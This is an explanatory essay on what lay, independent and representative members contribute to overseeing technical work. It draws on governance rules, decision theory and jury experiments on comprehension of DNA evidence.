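# What lay members contribute to the oversight of highly technical systems

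## Who lay overseers are and what they are asked to judge

Many organisations that do technical work answer to a body that includes people without training in that work. Company boards have outside directors. A research ethics committee, which must approve a study on people before it starts, usually has members who are neither doctors nor scientists. Juries decide whether a drug caused an injury, and governments ask panels of citizens, usually chosen by lot, for advice on subjects such as genetic testing or nuclear waste. Boards that oversee safety at artificial intelligence (AI) companies raise the same question as these older bodies: what can people add to the oversight of work they could not do themselves, and what will they miss that an expert would catch?

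### Lay, independent and representative

A lay member is an overseer with no professional training or experience in the field the body oversees. A domain expert has their main training or career in that field. Lay status depends on the subject, so a tax lawyer is a lay member of a committee on heart surgery but a domain expert on a tax committee.

An independent member has no employment, financial or family tie to the organisation under oversight. Being lay is a separate quality, though people often confuse the two. If an aircraft maker appoints to its board a retired engineer who spent a career designing aircraft for another firm, that director is independent but not lay. A hospital's staff lawyer who has no medical training and sits on its ethics committee is lay, but isn't independent because the hospital pays the lawyer's salary.

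A member, or more often a group of members, is representative to the extent that their backgrounds and views resemble those of the people the decisions affect. A retired judge on a committee that reviews diabetes trials in teenagers may be lay and independent yet have very little in common with the teenagers. A panel of a hundred people drawn by lot from a whole country should resemble the country, so it will probably include a nurse or two.

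Official definitions vary. PPI Network's *Key considerations for PPI membership on Research Ethics Committees* (2025), an Irish guide to patient and public involvement (PPI), cites two. Under the first, lay members must be independent of the institution and have no part in scientific, clinical or legal work. Under the second, they need only have no job or primary professional interest in health or care research. The hospital lawyer is lay only under the second, because the first excludes both the hospital's own staff and anyone in legal work. The guide also separates lay members from patients, whom it treats as "experts by experience", although a patient without professional training is lay under the definition given earlier.

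American regulators have also had trouble defining "nonscientist". In 2011 a federal advisory committee, SACHRP, compared two agencies' guidance in its *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*. One agency counted as scientists only people with a biomedical or behavioural outlook, so a geologist could fill the nonscientist's seat. The other, the Food and Drug Administration, wanted nonscientists to have little or no scientific or medical training, and ruled out a lawyer who was also a nurse. SACHRP preferred to consider the work a person does, and would have let a long-serving primary school teacher with advanced training in psychology sit as a nonscientist.

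Titles on a committee's roster can also mislead. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership and Expertise* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025), which covers 38 studies from around the world, cites evidence that some lay or community seats go to retired doctors and scientists, or to people close to the university whose research they review. A study that compares "lay" with "expert" members by title will then count some domain experts as lay and understate any real difference between the groups.

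### The rules behind each role

The rules that put outsiders on these bodies select for different things, and only some of them select for lay people.

| Body | Lay | Independent | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of a US listed company | No requirement | More than half of the directors | No requirement |
| US ethics committee | At least one nonscientist | At least one person with no tie to the institution | Varied backgrounds, but no sampling |
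| UK ethics committee | At least one lay member | Members declare conflicts and may have to withdraw | Members should reflect the public's views |
| US federal jury | No requirement | Judges dismiss jurors with ties to the parties | Random draw from a cross-section of the community |
| Citizen panel | No general rule | Up to the organisers | Draw by lot, usually balanced on age, sex and similar traits |

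The US rules on company boards date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. To carry out the act, the SEC (2003), the federal securities regulator, barred stock exchanges from listing any company if a member of its board's audit committee, which oversees the accounts, takes consulting fees from the company or is otherwise affiliated with it. In November 2003 the SEC also approved exchange rules that require most of a company's directors to be independent.

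Under the current listing manual of the New York Stock Exchange, NYSE (2026), a director is not independent if the company has employed them within the past three years, or has paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve-month period within those years, apart from fees for serving on the board. The board must also find that the director has no other material relationship with the company. A large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, so the exchange's definition of independence is looser than the one above. An engineer who left the company's own design office four years ago could qualify. Companies in which one holder has more than half of the votes do not need a majority of independent directors.

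These rules create seats for independent directors, and lay people fill them only as a by-product. The only knowledge the rules require is of finance. Under the NYSE manual, every audit committee member must be financially literate, or become so within a reasonable time, and at least one must have accounting or financial management expertise. Another SEC rule from 2003 requires companies to disclose whether the committee has a financial expert. No listing rule requires any director to understand how the company's product works. A drug maker or chip designer can therefore comply fully even if no director outside management could read a technical report unaided.

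The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, governs research on people in the United States. American ethics committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) each must have at least five members. These must include one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution, either personally or through immediate family. The nonscientist and the outsider need not be the same person. A hospital could meet both requirements with its staff lawyer and an unaffiliated biologist, and so have no member who is both lay and independent. The board may invite outside specialists to help with a difficult study, but they cannot vote.

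In the United Kingdom, at least a third of the members of an ethics committee reviewing trials of medicines long had to be lay. *Schedule 2 Additional Provisions Relating to Ethics Committees* (2015) set out this rule, limited committees to 18 members, and defined "lay" as anyone who did not fit its definition of an expert. Former doctors and dentists always counted as experts, but a former nurse with no research background could be a lay member. To prevent people with close ties to health care from filling all the lay places, the schedule held at least half of those places to a stricter test. A full meeting also required at least one lay member who had never been a health professional or held a post in a health service body.

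*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) replaced these rules on 28 April 2026. A committee now needs five members, and a full meeting needs five people present, one of them lay. The regulations now define a lay member directly, as someone with no formal qualification related to clinical research or healthcare and no professional experience in either. The smallest lawful meeting used to be seven people with one guaranteed lay member, so the guaranteed lay share of a meeting has risen from one in seven to one in five. However, lay people are no longer guaranteed a third of the committee's membership.

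In practice, lay members still make up roughly a third of the committees' membership. Westmore (2026), chief executive of the Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs England's committees, reports in *People like you review health and social care research studies* that the service had over 900 members, of whom more than 280, or about 31 per cent, were lay. Lay members also held around a third of chair and vice-chair posts. Some have experience of science or the health service. HRA guidance lists vets, people with science degrees, hospital managers and administrators at drug companies among those who may count as lay.

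A UK research ethics committee has a narrower remit than its membership might suggest. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026) asks members to judge whether a study's expected benefits outweigh its risks and burdens, and whether the researchers will obtain proper consent. The study's sponsor and its expert reviewers assess the quality of the science, and members do not re-examine it. Members take the applicant's information on trust and may call on a specialist referee, who advises but does not vote. On paper, much of the technical work is over before a lay member sees the file, but this division is harder to keep in a meeting. Morton (2021), in *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, observed eight committee meetings in England and interviewed members, and found that reviewers asked about a study's design and whether the research was worth doing.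 They probably could not avoid such questions, since a study too badly designed to teach anything has no benefit to set against its risks.

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in serious criminal cases, and the Seventh preserves it in many civil ones. A 1968 statute requires federal courts to draw jurors at random from a fair cross-section of the community. Some jurors may have relevant expertise. US lawyers can remove a few jurors without giving a reason, and may use that power against someone who knows the science. England ended most professional exemptions from jury service in 2004, so a doctor there can serve on a jury that hears medical evidence. The parties choose the expert witnesses, the judge rules on whether they may testify, and the jury decides what happened, using a standard of proof that the law sets in advance.

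Most citizen panels have no standing legal basis. A ministry, parliament or research body decides to hold one, writes its question and sends out invitations at random. The organisers then draw a group from those who accept, matching it to the population on traits such as age, sex and region. The group hears and questions experts over several days and then writes recommendations, which the sponsor is usually free to ignore. Some panels do have a standing legal basis, such as the permanent citizens' council that the German-speaking region of Belgium set up by decree in 2019. The selection method gives panels a better claim to be representative than any of the other bodies, though only among people willing to give up several days.

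An AI safety board is a board, board committee or trust with formal power over an AI developer's safety decisions or over who makes them. Its members may be lay or expert, and need not be independent of the developer.

### Why have lay members at all

Supporters of lay membership give several reasons, and each is a claim that evidence could bear out or undermine.

The most common argument for lay members is independence. The NYSE manual requires a majority of independent directors on the ground that they will improve oversight and make damaging conflicts of interest less likely. Even if that is true, it supports appointing outsiders but not necessarily lay people, because an expert from another organization could be just as independent. The argument for lay members also depends on the premise that experts in a small field have trained together, review one another's work and may want jobs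 from one another, so only someone from outside the field is really independent. This is plausible in some fields but much less so in large ones.

Another reason is that lay members bring the public's values to questions that are partly about values, such as how much risk is acceptable. Tumilty and colleagues mention a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than federal regulations would class them. This does not settle who is right, since the participants may have cared more about the harms or may have overestimated them. The argument also depends on lay members holding roughly the public's views. HRA recruitment policy requires members to reflect those views, but one lay person in a meeting of five cannot represent them statistically.

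The claim about plain language is more modest and easier to check. Westmore describes lay members asking whether participants would understand what they would have to do in a study and whether the researchers have explained the risks clearly. One could test this by giving participants consent forms from before and after lay review and seeing which they understand better. An alternative to lay review is to try the form on a few patients.

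Legitimacy is a separate reason to include lay members, because it could hold even if they never improved a decision. People may trust a ruling more, or volunteer for research more readily, when they know that someone like them took part. Testing this requires evidence about trust, which would not show whether the decisions were more accurate. Greater trust could even be worrying if the lay members understood little of what the body approved.

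A final hope is that outsiders will question assumptions that everyone in the field stopped noticing years ago. SACHRP gave a similar reason for the nonscientist's seat when it cited the need for someone who does not identify with the researchers. But a person who can ask a good question may still be unable to tell a good answer from a confident evasion.

### How researchers measure performance

Usually nobody can mark an overseer's decisions right or wrong, which makes all of this harder to settle. One reviewer in Morton's study wondered how many times researchers may reasonably take blood from a screaming baby for research rather than treatment, and there is nowhere to look up the answer. Two overseers may agree on the odds of harm and still disagree about the decision because one minds a needless delay more than the other.

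Even when a decision has a right answer in principle, it is often impossible to find out what it was. A committee that refuses a trial never learns what would have happened, and one that approves a trial that goes wrong may still have made a sensible decision. Suppose a careful committee approves 50 studies a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, and a lax one approves 50 with a 2 per cent chance. On average, the careful committee would see one bad outcome every two years and the lax one would see one a year, so an observer would need decades of records to tell them apart with any confidence. Experimenters can get round this by writing a case with a deliberate flaw and seeing who spots it, but such cases are simpler than real ones, and everyone else has to rely on indirect measures of how well a committee decides.

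One way to assess lay judgment is to measure how often it agrees with a professional's. Researchers ask the judge who sat through a trial what verdict they would have given, and compare it with the jury's. This method assumes the professional is right, but professionals make mistakes and disagree with one another. A jury would score worse for correcting a judge's error, and a lay committee member could score perfectly by copying an expert, without contributing anything.

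Questions about comprehension have right answers, so a researcher can test whether jurors understood a DNA statistic or the judge's instructions. But understanding is only one part of good judgment. A juror can follow all the evidence and still weigh it badly, and a jury can reach a sound verdict when only two members understood the statistics, if the others listen to those two.

Other researchers use minutes or recordings to track how often lay members speak, on what subjects, and whether the committee changes anything as a result. The weakness of this method is that how much members speak is not a reliable measure of their influence. A member may talk at length to no effect. Members may also improve an application without speaking at the meeting, because the applicants knew that a lay reader would see it and wrote it more clearly.

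Later outcomes, such as accidents, restated accounts or share prices, are closest to what people care about, but they have many causes besides the overseers. Companies choose their directors, and a firm may appoint more outsiders because it is in trouble, so independent boards can appear associated with bad results.

The remaining evidence is members' own reports, from surveys and interviews. These are easy to collect and can reveal what a transcript would not, such as a member's reluctance to speak. But people are poor judges of their own usefulness and may overrate or underrate it. Research on ethics committees relies on this kind of evidence more than any other. Of the 38 studies that Tumilty and colleagues found, 19 were surveys and 13 were interview studies.

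## What theory predicts about non-expert judgment

None of these measures can show on its own how well lay members judge, so it helps to know what results to expect. The five relevant theories differ mainly in their assumptions about what lay members know, what everyone wants, and whether the question being judged has a right answer. Psychological research on expert intuition helps show how much better experts should judge than lay people.

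### Can many weak judges beat one strong one?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is right when a group chooses between two options, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right and that their errors are statistically independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. When each member's chance of being right is above one half, a majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. When that chance is below one half, adding members makes the majority less accurate.

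If eleven lay members are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that exactly k are right is C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from eleven. Summing this for k from six to eleven gives about a 75 per cent chance that the majority is right. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the evidence misleads people without training, that chance falls to about 25 per cent. A single expert who is right 80 per cent of the time is more reliable than either group. A group would need 17 members who are each right 60 per cent of the time to match the expert, and with 101 such members the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

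Suppose a board of eleven has one expert, who is right 80 per cent of the time, and ten lay members, who are each right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the expert alone. If the board instead follows the expert unless at least seven lay members disagree, it is right 83 per cent of the time. The expert's opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 4 and each lay member's by only 1.5, so the lay members need a net lead of four votes to outweigh the expert. People much less accurate than the expert can therefore still improve the decision, provided their errors are independent of one another's and of the expert's.

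Shared errors reduce this gain and can eliminate it. If all eleven members adopt the conclusion of the same briefing, their votes are worth no more than one, and the majority is right 60 per cent of the time. In a milder and more realistic case, suppose the evidence is straightforward 70 per cent of the time, and each member then has a 75 per cent chance of being right. The other 30 per cent of the time, it misleads everyone in the same way, and each member has a 25 per cent chance. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of eleven is right only about 69 per cent of the time. Adding members cannot raise this above 70 per cent, because a large group gets nearly all the misleading cases wrong.

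The main objection to using the theorem is that its assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Lay members usually become competent by reading the same papers, hearing the same staff and talking to one another, and this makes their errors more alike. Experts have the same problem. Three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time would reach a correct majority 90 per cent of the time if they erred independently, but three who trained in the same school may do little better than one.

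The theorem also assumes a question with two possible answers, but an ethics committee can approve a study, refuse it or ask for changes. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, Condorcet found that his method easily leads to contradictions with three or more options. A question of values may also have no right answer for a majority to find.

### Outsiders who know less than insiders

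Condorcet's voters all want the right answer, but the people who know most on a company board may want something else. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) models a board of insiders, who work for the company, and outsiders, who want whatever is best for its owners. The board chooses the size of a project, and profit falls with the square of the gap between that size and the best one. The insiders know part of what determines the best size. The outsiders can learn another part, such as how similar investments usually turn out, but only with effort. Insiders gain personally from large projects, so they always want one bigger than is best for the owners.

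Suppose that the best budget is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $12 million and that the outsiders have no knowledge of their own about it. The insiders know the best figure but want to spend $2 million more. Loss is the square of the error in millions of dollars. If the outsiders let the insiders decide, the loss is 4. If the outsiders decide themselves, their best choice is $6 million, and the average loss is 12.

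Asking the insiders for the figure is only partly useful, because they would inflate any exact number that the outsiders would believe. In the model, the insiders can credibly reveal only whether the best budget is above or below $2 million. The outsiders then choose $7 million or $1 million and lose 7 on average, which is still worse than leaving the decision to the biased insiders. With a bias of $4 million, nothing the insiders say about the figure is credible, and the outsiders do better to decide without information. They lose 12 that way, compared with 16 if they let the insiders decide.

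Harris and Raviv conclude that owners are sometimes better off when insiders control the board, contrary to the thinking behind the listing rules. This happens when the insiders' knowledge matters so much more than the outsiders' that it outweighs the insiders' bias. Adding outsiders also helps less than Condorcet's theorem would suggest, because each outsider studies less when someone else might do it.

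It makes no difference who has control when outsiders know nothing useful and insiders are only mildly biased, because the outsiders leave the decisions to the insiders anyway. Harris and Raviv apply similar reasoning to audit committees, assuming that executives know everything the outsiders know about the company's earnings, and more. Unless the executives have a strong urge to inflate earnings, the outsiders accept their figures, and the accounts are no more accurate than if insiders ran the committee. But when the bias is severe, even ignorant outsiders can be useful. Harris and Raviv describe experiments by Gillette and colleagues in which outsiders with no information could veto projects that would lose money on average. In the vast majority of cases, only the profitable projects went ahead.

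*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) reduces the problem to one quantity, the information cost, which is how hard it is for an outsider to learn what insiders know. A higher cost lowers a company's value whoever controls the board, but lowers it more under outsiders. Outsider control is therefore better below a critical cost, C*, and worse above it. Suppose a company is worth 112 − 4C under outsiders and 100 − C under insiders, where C is the information cost. The two values are equal when C is 4, so C* is 4. The company is worth 9 more under outsiders when C is 1, and 6 less when C is 6.

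Duchin and colleagues assume that the chief executive chooses the board and gets some private benefit from insider control. A law requiring more outsiders can then help some companies, whereas it could only do harm if every company already had the best board for its circumstances. If the private benefit is worth 6, the chief executive in the example accepts outsiders only when they add more than 6, which happens only when the cost is below 2. Companies with a cost between 2 and 4 then have insider boards that outsiders would improve. A law that forces outsiders onto every board helps these companies and harms those with a cost above 4. Duchin and colleagues tested this prediction with company data.

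This approach is weakest in assuming that outsiders understand their own limits. In Harris and Raviv's model, outsiders can compare the harm their ignorance would do with the harm the insiders' bias would do. Real overseers may not know how large either is, so they might defer to a persuasive executive or overrule a sound one. A board that has its own technical staff or can call in outside experts should also be able to reduce the harm from its ignorance.

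### Choosing between two experts

If lay members call in an outside expert who contradicts the insiders, they have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice, who cannot judge the subject directly, could be justified in believing one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, other experts' assessments of their competence (including formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their past record of being right.

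Lay people have difficulty judging experts by their arguments because much of a technical argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which people outside the field cannot tell are true or false. A lay person may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman treats this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Quick and fluent answers are much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

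Counting the experts who endorse a claim is misleading if they copied one another. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. For a lay person who began undecided, the endorsement makes the claim twice as likely to be true as false, a probability of 67 per cent. If a second expert with the same reliability independently reaches the same view, the odds double again and the probability rises to 80 per cent. If the second expert copies the first, the probability stays at 67 per cent.

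Goldman proves that when one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who believes whatever the first expert believes therefore adds no evidence, despite being exactly as reliable as the first expert.

Qualifications have a similar weakness, because they show only that established members of a field approve of someone. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who criticized the mental health profession for having many credentials but doubtful expertise.

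Information about experts' interests is often easier for a lay person to get and understand. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. This kind of evidence helps less when every expert may have something to gain. Guerrero (2016) suggests in *Living with Ignorance* that people are often, perhaps mostly, in that position.

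Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. In the same way, someone who can't repair a car can tell whether a mechanic's repairs work. But a juror can't research an expert witness's record during a trial, and an expert on rare disasters may not have much of a record.

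A lay person can make good use of an obvious conflict of interest or a public track record, some use of an unanswered objection, and little use of the technical argument itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem because attempts to solve it won't reliably move people from doubt to a better justified judgment. That seems too strong when one expert is plainly compromised, but the concern is more serious in a trial, where each side can hire a well-qualified witness with nothing obvious to discredit them.

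### Doing a science, talking about it and judging its practitioners

Goldman's division into experts and novices leaves out people in between. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe several intermediate positions in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is the ability to add to a science, and interactional expertise is the ability to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists who work in it. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may acquire interactional expertise without ever being able to contribute to the physics. Even this takes hard work, and Collins and Evans admit that some sociologists never learned enough to analyse certain fields to their own satisfaction. A lay member who reads committee papers once a month is unlikely to acquire interactional expertise quickly, but might after ten years of service.

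People can also judge scientists without knowing much of the science, an ability Collins and Evans call discrimination. They can ask whether a person has made unreliable claims before, whether the claims are consistent, and whether they look self-serving. Most people who follow the news know that mainstream science has rejected cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy near room temperature. They have not assessed any evidence, and they know far less about the subject than Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field and still believed in it. They rely on what they have heard about the scientific community.

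After fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, local farmers had practical knowledge to offer as well as the ability to judge experts' claims. They knew well how their sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on the fells, and officials needed this knowledge to limit the damage. The official scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans, who draw on a study by Brian Wynne, reject the phrase "lay expertise" and regard the farmers as experts without certificates. Although the farmers were lay people on questions of radiation, they were domain experts on hill sheep. They had also dealt for years with the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant and had learned to question what its managers told them.

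Collins and Evans also group scientists outside their own specialism with the general public and give them no special authority. Such scientists may even be too confident, because they get a simplified account of a disputed result and become certain sooner than specialists, who hear every objection. The managers of large scientific projects are a partial exception. They may be unable to do the work they supervise, but if they have done related science, they understand what is involved. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise. A retired chemist on an engineering committee might have some of it, but might also be more confident than the evidence warrants.

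Collins and Evans propose dividing decisions about technology into a technical part, which belongs to people with relevant expertise, certified or not, and a political part, in which everyone with a stake has rights. Critics object that nobody can tell who the real experts are until the dispute is over. Collins and Evans answer that politicians have to decide before then, so they must choose their experts somehow. A harder problem is that somebody must first decide which parts of a question are technical, and experts have an interest in making those parts as large as possible.

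### How much risk is too much?

A short calculation suggests one place to draw the line. Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to release a new system, such as an automatic insulin pump, or hold it back. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, G the benefit lost by holding back a safe system, and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Releasing it has an expected loss of pL, because harm follows only if the system is dangerous. Holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − p)G, because this costs something only if the system is safe. The overseer should therefore hold back if

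pL > (1 − p)G.

Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) > G, and so

p > G/(G + L).

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If L is nine times G, the overseer should hold back when the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. If L is 99 times G, the threshold is 1 per cent.

Estimating p is technical work that requires test results and knowledge of how pumps fail. G and L depend partly on technical facts too, such as how many patients a faulty pump would injure. But somebody must also weigh a few deaths against easier treatment for thousands of people, and an engineering degree doesn't help with that. If the engineers put p at 5 per cent, two members can reach different decisions without either making a technical mistake. A member who thinks L is nine times G has a threshold of 10 per cent and will release the pump, while one who thinks it is 49 times G has a threshold of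 2 per cent and will hold it back.

The formula also shows that a lay member doesn't need a precise estimate of p when all the plausible values fall on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent, the pump stays off the market whether p is 20 per cent or 60 per cent. But if one expert estimates 3 per cent and another 15 per cent, the lay member again faces Goldman's problem of deciding which expert to trust.

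Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments about this risk, since how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. His argument is the main objection to dividing the work so that experts supply p and lay members supply G and L. A pathologist who can't tell whether a slide shows a tumour may still have to record it one way or the other. Recording every doubtful slide as a tumour produces a higher estimate of danger than recording none, so values can affect p before the overseers see it.

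Experts can reduce the problem by reporting a range instead of a single figure, but they are unlikely to explain every small choice behind it. Lay members could usefully ask how the experts treated doubtful cases, even if they couldn't produce the estimate themselves. The formula doesn't specify whose values should count.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

The case for leaving p to experts depends on their being good at estimating it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for expecting an expert's intuition to be accurate. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had studied firefighters whose quick decisions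 were remarkably good.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, using signs that included some not in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition, and Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts made no better forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His hunches came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

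The same person can be skilled at one task and poor at another. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as the money customers owe but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Neither the professionals nor the people overseeing them can easily tell where the skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide because it often reflects how consistent the information is rather than its quality. A board that believes whichever expert sounds most certain will therefore make avoidable mistakes.

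When the available cues predict outcomes only weakly, a simple formula is often at least as accurate as a professional. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate than people in 63 of the studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. In such fields, a lay member who asks to see the statistics may contribute more than another specialist who relies on intuition.

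Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgments are not significantly more likely to be true. The nurses suggest that this is too sweeping. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that there has been a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

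Overseers often fail to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. Even an ethics committee chair with twenty years' service may have had little useful feedback, since the trials a committee refuses never take place. But these conditions apply to intuition, and much expert work depends on calculation. An engineer can work out the load on a bridge unlike any built before. Where experts do badly because the cues are poor, there is no reason to expect lay people to do better.

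### Predictions the evidence can test

If real groups behave like those in Condorcet's jury theorem, adding lay members should improve accuracy on questions that most of them would get right alone, and reduce it on questions that most would get wrong. The improvement should shrink when members all rely on the same source. Discussion could raise or lower accuracy, since it spreads both good information and mistakes.

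The information-cost model predicts that outsiders will improve results at organisations they can easily understand and worsen results at those they cannot. These effects could cancel out, so an average effect of zero would not refute the model. Finding that outsiders do just as well at organisations that are hard to understand would be strong evidence against it.

Goldman's analysis suggests that lay people should notice a conflict of interest more readily than a flaw in a technical method. An opposing expert should help them most by showing that the first expert cannot answer a specific criticism. If lay people reach the same verdict on sound and unsound science when the presentation is equally polished, they are not using the arguments.

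Collins and Evans's distinctions imply that lay members should ask better technical questions after years of service, and that scientists from distant fields should be little better than other educated people at finding errors. The threshold calculation implies that members who accept the same estimate of danger will still sometimes disagree about whether to go ahead. If such disagreements are rare, including lay members' values will change few decisions. If Kahneman and Klein are right, experts should judge much better than lay people where feedback is quick and patterns are regular, but only slightly better, if at all, when they rely on intuition to predict rare or distant events.

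## Experiments on how non-experts weigh technical evidence

Researchers can test some of these predictions by writing their own cases and giving only some groups help. One of the most realistic experiments of this kind took place in a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, in late 2003. For *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) recruited 480 people who had come in for jury service but were not needed that day. They formed sixty juries of eight, showed each a 70-minute film of a robbery trial, and asked for a unanimous verdict.

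### A trial about two hairs

In the film, a masked man robs a bank and drops a hooded sweatshirt as he flees. Police find two hairs in the hood, and the FBI compares their mitochondrial DNA with the defendant's. This DNA lies outside the cell's nucleus, and laboratories can often extract it from hairs that contain too little nuclear DNA to test. It identifies people less precisely than nuclear DNA does, because people inherit it only from their mothers and share it with everyone in their maternal line.

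The two expert witnesses agreed that the samples matched but disagreed about how many other men would also match. The FBI's analyst had not found the mitochondrial DNA type among the 5,071 white people in the agency's database. He therefore put its frequency at 1 in 5,072, which meant about six white men in the town. The defence's geneticist cited heteroplasmy, in which one person carries two slightly different versions of this DNA. Because of it, the FBI does not rule out a suspect who differs from a sample at only one point. Nine people in the database differed at one point, so she put the frequency at 10 in 5,072, or about 57 men in the town.

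The sixty juries were in six groups of ten. One group got no help, and the other five could take notes. Of those five, one had no other aid, one could send written questions to a DNA expert, one had a checklist that took jurors through the evidence step by step, and one had a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary and the same checklist. The last group had all of these aids. Every juror answered eight factual questions about the DNA after the film and again after deliberating.

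According to *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007), the jurors closely matched the county's jury pool in age, sex and race. Not all were lay people in the strict sense, since seventy-seven had moderate or substantial work experience involving science or mathematics. The jobs that jurors listed ranged from computer programming to cardiac surgery. If jurors were assigned to juries at random, about three-quarters of the juries had at least one person with such experience, who was probably used to working with numbers but unlikely to be an expert on DNA.

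### Which facts the jurors grasped

Jurors did best on points that both experts had made. Even before deliberating, 89 per cent knew that nuclear DNA is better than mitochondrial DNA for identifying people, and 84 per cent knew that mitochondrial DNA does not come from both parents.

A harder test involved the defendant's half-brother, who lived in the same town and had the same father but a different mother. Nobody in the film explained that this ruled him out as a source of the matching hairs, so jurors had to work it out from the rule about maternal inheritance. After deliberation, 90 per cent did. Hans and colleagues found that all but three of the juries discussed him.

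Results were weaker on technical detail. Before deliberation, 59 per cent of jurors correctly identified what counts as a match, and 58 per cent correctly answered that the laboratory compares about 600 points in the sequence. Because jurors could guess, these figures overstate what they knew. On the question about the 600 points, 20 per cent said they didn't know and about 22 per cent were wrong. If those who guessed were as likely to be right as wrong, only around 36 per cent knew the answer.

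Heteroplasmy was the most difficult subject and the one the experts disagreed on. The prosecutor wrongly argued that it was irrelevant because the defendant did not have it. The question was how many other men the test would fail to rule out. About two-thirds of jurors answered correctly on the questionnaire. But when Hans and colleagues studied transcripts of the deliberations, they found that several jurors repeated the prosecutor's mistake, and some used it to dismiss the defence expert altogether. The questionnaire alone would have overstated how well jurors used the concept.

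Jurors with more education, especially those who had taken more science and mathematics courses, scored higher. Those who expressed more reservations about science in general scored lower, even after the researchers controlled for education. Jurors with higher scores also tended to believe more strongly that the defendant was guilty. Those whose written definition of mitochondrial DNA contained nothing correct put the chance that he was the robber at 55 per cent on average, compared with 74 per cent for those who made at least two correct statements. Jurors who understood the match may have given it more weight, but better-educated jurors may also simply be more willing to believe the prosecution.

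### Errors about probability

The rarer a DNA type is, the more a match should change a juror's opinion. Suppose a juror puts the odds that the hairs are the defendant's at 1 to 100, based on other evidence such as his scar and his sudden supply of cash. About 0.2 per cent of men would match by chance, according to the defence expert's figures. The match then multiplies the odds by 1/0.002, or 500, assuming the laboratory made no mistake and the true source would certainly match. The new odds are 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent.

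Jurors can give a DNA match too much weight or too little. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy reasons that since only 0.2 per cent of innocent men would match, the chance that this man is innocent is 0.2 per cent. That ignores the other evidence. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, call the opposite mistake the relevance fallacy. A juror who makes it reasons that since dozens of other men would also match, the DNA is worthless. That would leave the probability at about 1 per cent, although the match has eliminated nearly everyone else in town.

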